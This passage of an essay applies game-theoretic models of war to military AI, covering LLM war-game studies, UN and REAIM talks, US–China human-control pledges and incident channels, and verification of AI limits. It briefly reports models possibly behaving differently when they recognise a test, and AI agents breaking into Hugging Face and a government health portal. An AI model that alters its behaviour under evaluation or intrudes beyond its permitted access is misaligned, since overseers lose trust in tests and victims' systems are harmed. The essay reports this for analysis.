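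Fixed options can also make a model look less cooperative than it is. In the arms control questions, GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate about 70 per cent of the time. But when Jensen and colleagues let the eight models reject the listed options in a small sample of these questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

A model loses nothing in a simulated war, and it might answer differently than it would in real use if it recognises the test. Cobben and colleagues had another model search the written reasoning of ten models for signs of this, which it found in only 0.34 per cent of cases. This is reassuring about the most obvious form of the problem, but the search could not detect anything the models did not write down.

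Language models are also trained on the books and articles that set out these theories. When a model's answer appeals to credibility or works backwards from the last period, it may be repeating what strategists have written. The games are therefore poor independent evidence that the theories describe how governments behave. Chupilkin recommends using them to explore mechanisms and generate hypotheses, not to replace historical research or experiments with people.

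Results for any one model also go out of date quickly. Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies, and providers withdrew Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their tests. An armed force would add its own documents and instructions to a model, so it would need to test the complete system it planned to use.

These experiments let the model decide, but in a real crisis it would more likely advise a person. Jensen and colleagues describe a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a war game about the United States and China. An expert might reject aggressive advice from a model, or defer to it under pressure. Comparing officials who receive a model's advice with officials who do not would show how much the advice changes their decisions. Jensen and colleagues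 call for research on how people and models decide together.

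## Institutions for military AI tested against the theory

By December 2026, governments had signed several declarations about military AI and opened two sets of talks, but no treaty limited it. The models described so far suggest asking which cause of war each arrangement deals with, whether states would keep to it without outside enforcement, and whether it might lead them to arm more. Diplomats rarely justify these arrangements in game-theoretic terms, so applying the models to them is mostly inference.

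### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. For more than ten years its members have also discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted a binding treaty on them by the end of 2026. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, the members instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said the conference had missed an opportunity.

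CCW members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Consensus among 128 members would be hard to reach even on an uncontroversial text. If each member had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting, at least one would object 72 per cent of the time. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations. A majority is enough there, but the Assembly's resolutions on such matters do not bind its members.

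A smaller group of states could write its own treaty, as opponents of landmines did in 1997, but that would do little for a state whose main rival stayed outside. In the stag hunt described earlier, a state holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too, and other countries' signatures do not make it surer. The CCW's consensus rule at least ensures that the states with the most advanced weapons accept whatever the CCW adopts, though they may accept only rules that would not change what they do.

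Effective limits could reduce the risk of war by preventing some accidental clashes and by making leaders risk more of their own soldiers, which would keep the expected losses from war high and the bargaining range wide. But the two-year timetable might encourage arming in the meantime. If a state expects a 2028 ban to exempt existing systems, it has a reason to deploy new ones in 2027.

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Inspectors would find it hard to verify compliance, because it depends on software. A drone that attacks only tanks when inspected could attack people after its next update.

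### Declarations of good practice

In other forums, states have promised to use military AI responsibly without limiting how much of it they have. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. There the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to test systems thoroughly, to review their legality and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at the third REAIM summit, held in Spain in February 2026, signed the final declaration, and that the United States and China did not.

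Most armed forces would want to do these things anyway, because an unreliable weapon can harm its own side, so the promises are easy to keep in calm times. They are hardest to keep in a race, when a state may skip tests for fear that its rival will deploy first. A state could calm its rival's fear only by doing something a reckless state would not do. A reckless state can sign a declaration as easily as a careful one, so in Kydd's model signing does not distinguish between them. Inviting foreign officers to watch the tests would be more convincing, because a state that had skipped its tests would have nothing to show them.

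China has supported international rules in other ways. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* describes a November 2026 joint statement in which the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers backed multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN. It mentions no specific limits on weapons.

### Human control of military decisions

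In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a broader understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation began.

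It is unclear how much Trump and Xi agreed on. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). In the Chinese account, reproduced in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI should always remain under human control but did not mention military operations. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

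The bargaining model suggests why the nuclear promise is easier to keep than the broader one. Suppose A and B are equally strong, v is 0.8, and they settle in the middle of the bargaining range, so each gets 0.50. If A lets its forces respond to attacks without waiting for human approval, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and its share of a settlement rises to 0.58. But the system might start a war by mistake. A would expect 0.48 from a conventional war, so it gains by automating unless the risk of such a mistake is above 80 per cent. If the war would be nuclear and give A a payoff of −10, A gains only if the risk is below about 0.8 per cent.

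The table shows the payoffs when each automated system has a 5 per cent chance of starting a conventional war.

| | B keeps human approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | A 0.500, B 0.500 | A 0.415, B 0.575 |
| **A automates** | A 0.575, B 0.415 | A 0.490, B 0.490 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the two states divide a new prize every year, the threat of losing the agreement can deter them from cheating, but only if they are very patient. A state that cheats gains 0.075 a year until its rival responds, and then loses just 0.010 a year. The discount factor has to be at least 0.88 if the rival responds after one year, and about 0.98 if it takes five.

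Five years may not be too pessimistic. B might see A's forces react faster without being able to tell whether A has removed people from the decision or only trained them better. A could also keep an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must take, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He also said the Chinese armed forces have sought to use AI to act faster than their adversaries.

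### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue between American and Chinese officials in September 2026. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments, except that the White House refers to "SI" and the Chinese State Council to "AI". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November he also expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives 27 November as the date of the second round.

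The channel addresses misunderstandings in which one state knows an incident was accidental and the other does not. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gives two recent examples of incidents that might trigger a warning. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese hospital or power station, China might take it for an American attack.

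Suppose that 70 per cent of intrusions by B's AI agents into A's networks are accidents and 30 per cent are deliberate attacks. B notices five out of seven accidents in time and reports them to A through a warning channel. It never warns A of a deliberate attack, because that would spoil the attack, so A can believe any warning it receives. But if A discovers an intrusion and has received no warning, the probability that it is deliberate rises from 30 to 60 per cent. If A retaliates whenever it thinks an attack is more likely than not, the channel leads it to retaliate against the accidents that B fails to notice, which it would otherwise have tolerated.

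The channel is more useful when the two states are already suspicious of each other. If 60 per cent of intrusions were deliberate, A would retaliate against all of them without a channel. With a channel, B would report five of every seven accidents, and A would not retaliate against those. In both cases, B has to send the warning before A finds the intrusion, because a caught attacker will also call it an accident.

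B can only give warnings about accidents it knows of. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI says it did not establish until 20 July that they were probably responsible, so for a week the US government would have had nothing to report. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then the two would need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

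The channel should be fairly easy to maintain once it exists, because a state that reports an accident protects itself from retaliation. But a report may also reveal what the state's AI systems can do and where its controls are weak. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects such information.

Meirowitz and colleagues' finding that direct talks can encourage arming probably applies only weakly here, because this channel does not help either side win a larger share of anything. The channel could still encourage risk-taking, because governments that expect to be able to explain accidents away may let AI agents operate more freely, which could cause more accidents.

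The two countries' armed forces hold separate talks. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. They are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but differences within the US administration have slowed progress. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

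### The end of New START

None of these arrangements includes inspection. The best-known model for it was New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that the treaty expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but these stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

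The methods of inspection did not cause this. Inspectors knew how to count warheads on a missile, and both sides had accepted the risks of letting them in. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal with safe inspections can still end if one side decides the deal saves it too little. Similarly, better ways to verify limits on AI will not help if governments see no value in the limits. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia have since issued a joint statement that covers nuclear risk reduction, according to The Korea Times, but the statement does not bring back inspectors.

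*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* also argues that nuclear inspection is a poor template for AI in one respect. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as the neutrons a missile's warheads emit, which experts from either side can check against an objective standard. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will do harm. Researchers are studying what happens inside these systems, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

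### What inspectors could see

Inspections must detect cheating often enough to deter it without revealing so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack. Whether AI limits can meet both requirements depends on what they cover.

Large data centres are the easiest part of military AI to observe. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips. A site with 100,000 chips, each needing 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, would use 140 megawatts. That is more than 100,000 American homes use, and it is hard to hide from satellites or from anyone who watches the electricity grid. But to find out what the chips are doing, inspectors have to go inside or obtain records from the chips.

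Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden project used 1,000 of 100,000 chips, inspectors who checked the records of 300 chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the project's chips. But adapting an existing model to a military task takes far less computing than training a new one. If the project used only ten chips, the same inspection would miss it 97 per cent of the time.

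Random checks also fail if some chips are missing from the register. A state with five million chips could hide 2 per cent of them and fill a secret data centre with 100,000 chips. American export licences would be a poor basis for a register of China's chips. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own.

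The table applies the two requirements to four possible limits. The judgements are inferences from Coe and Vaynman's model.

| What the agreement limits | Could a rival detect a breach? | What inspectors might also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data centres | Often, from satellites and power use | Little, if they stay outside |
| Largest training runs | Yes, with access to chips or their records | How the developer trains its models |
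| Adapting existing models for military use | Rarely, because it takes few chips | Military data and plans |
| Weapons that attack without human approval | Hardly at all before their use in combat | The weapon's software and its weaknesses |

The first two limits resemble a ban on producing nuclear material, and the last two resemble a ban on turning that material into bombs, which is harder to check. But the limits that would do most to prevent accidental clashes are in the second group. Limits on data centres would restrict military AI only indirectly, and a deal would be less valuable to both states because they would lose the civilian uses of the same chips.

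Data centres may also become a less reliable guide to what a state can do. If better methods halved the number of chips needed for a given capability every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years. Deterrence by threat of sabotage also requires rivals to see each other's progress, and Barnett and Scher warn that this visibility is high now but could change. Such deterrence would also require security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough to let other governments spy on them and interfere.

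### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Coe and Vaynman's model implies that techniques for proving compliance while revealing less could make an agreement possible even if they caught no additional violations.

Nuclear physicists have worked on a similar problem. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to confirm that a warhead matches a genuine one without learning its design. The warhead's owner secretly loads each detector with a count before the test. If a genuine warhead would add 300 neutrons at one detector and 600 at another, the owner loads them with 700 and 400. A matching warhead brings both to 1,000, so the inspector sees the same number everywhere and learns nothing else. The owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the suspect warhead and which on one known to be genuine, so an owner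 who loaded them falsely would risk being caught. Researchers demonstrated the principle in 2016 with metal cubes, but no treaty has used it.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally record a hash of the model they are training. A hash is a short string of digits that changes completely if the model changes slightly, and nobody can reconstruct the model from it. Inspectors would collect hashes from a random sample of chips, and the developer would then rerun parts of its training on a computer that both sides trusted. If the results matched the hashes, the inspectors would know, without taking a copy of the model, that the developer had described its training truthfully.

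A more ambitious method is the zero-knowledge proof. A developer could use one to prove mathematically that a computation followed an agreed rule, without revealing its data or model. These proofs still take far more computing power than the computation they check, so they are practical only for models much smaller than the most advanced ones.

These proposals are much less mature than nuclear inspection was when the superpowers relied on it. No government has used them to check an arms agreement. Chips in use today would need changes to keep trustworthy records, and a sufficiently skilled state might tamper with them. Someone would have to build the computer that both sides trust, using parts that neither could secretly alter. Even a perfect proof of how a developer trained a model would not show how an army uses it.

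### Could a confidential mediator help?

A confidential mediator of the kind Hörner and colleagues describe would address a different problem, the two states' uncertainty about each other's strength. No government has proposed one for military AI, so we can only infer whether it could work. A mediator could in principle take a state's secret cyber weapons into account without disclosing them. But she could do little about the fear that one state will soon dominate the other, which is a commitment problem, or about the states' uncertainty over each other's willingness to fight.

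Few candidates for the role would be neutral. The Netherlands has promoted international rules for military AI, but it is home to ASML, which makes equipment for producing advanced chips. According to El Balad, the Dutch foreign minister opposes an American bill that would tighten restrictions on selling such equipment to China, so the Netherlands has its own stake in the US–China dispute. Switzerland, which presided over the CCW conference, has less at stake. A UN official might also serve, although the United States, China and Russia can each veto the choice of Secretary-General. Whoever took the role would have to protect both states' secrets from the world's best hackers, including those working for the two states.

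Software might fill part of the role, as a computer did in Casella and colleagues' experiment. A program could withdraw from a dispute when the procedure required it, which a diplomat who wants peace may find difficult. But the computer in the experiment did not make peace more frequent. Two governments would also have to agree on who wrote the program and where it ran.

Better surveillance could undermine a mediator even if she kept every secret. In the earlier example, a strong state that receives a proposal for an equal split thinks its rival is strong with probability 0.6875, and is just willing to accept. Suppose it also has an intelligence report that the rival is weak, and such reports are right 60 per cent of the time. Its estimate of the probability that the rival is strong then falls to 0.59, which raises the value of fighting to 0.53, so it refuses. To get it to accept again, with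 everything else fixed, the mediator would have to propose an equal split to only one in 33 unequal pairs instead of one in 22. Weak states would then do slightly worse, which would make arming more attractive.

Very good surveillance has the opposite effect, because states that can see each other's strength do not need a mediator. Problems arise in between, when AI gives each state enough information to distrust the mediator's proposals but not enough to do without her. These problems are worse if only one state has the information, or if each uses a different AI system and the conclusions differ.

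### The argument over AI arms control

Sceptics doubt that states can limit military AI or that they should try. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into their dead zone, where treaties are rare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* summarises a 2023 article in which Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed to further differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead the development of AI, researchers can make advances in small laboratories, and the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Kissinger and Allison still wanted the United States to begin talks with China.

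The Trump administration objects that limits would make the United States lose its lead. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent considers an American lead the best defence against Chinese models that attackers use in cyber operations. The United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A lead can protect a state while it lasts, but it can also give either side a motive for preventive war.

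Supporters of limits reply that waiting for perfect verification would also have ruled out much of nuclear arms control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* says it may be too early for treaties on AI, but recommends confidence-building measures like those both sides used during the Cold War, which reduce risk through openness rather than agreed limits. The incident channel fits this recommendation. The paper also calls on AI researchers to help develop verification methods now, since arms control experts cannot do so alone.

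Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would go much further. They want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, and they expect that governments will eventually need to use it. They argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want one to be possible. They rate the risk of war as low under a halt and high under either an American race for dominance or mutual threats of sabotage. These ratings are their own judgement, not the output of a model, and reveal little about how a halt would begin. The leading state would have the most to give up, and its rivals would have reason to build secretly while it waited.

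The two camps disagree partly about whether the most dangerous advances in AI will require thousands of chips. Kissinger and Allison's account implies that small laboratories can make these advances, which would leave little for inspectors to find. Barnett and Scher observe that today's leading models require thousands of chips, and if that remains true of the most dangerous advances, governments can at least count the chips. Counting them would help governments limit the race for more powerful AI, but it would not show whether a person still decides when a weapon fires.
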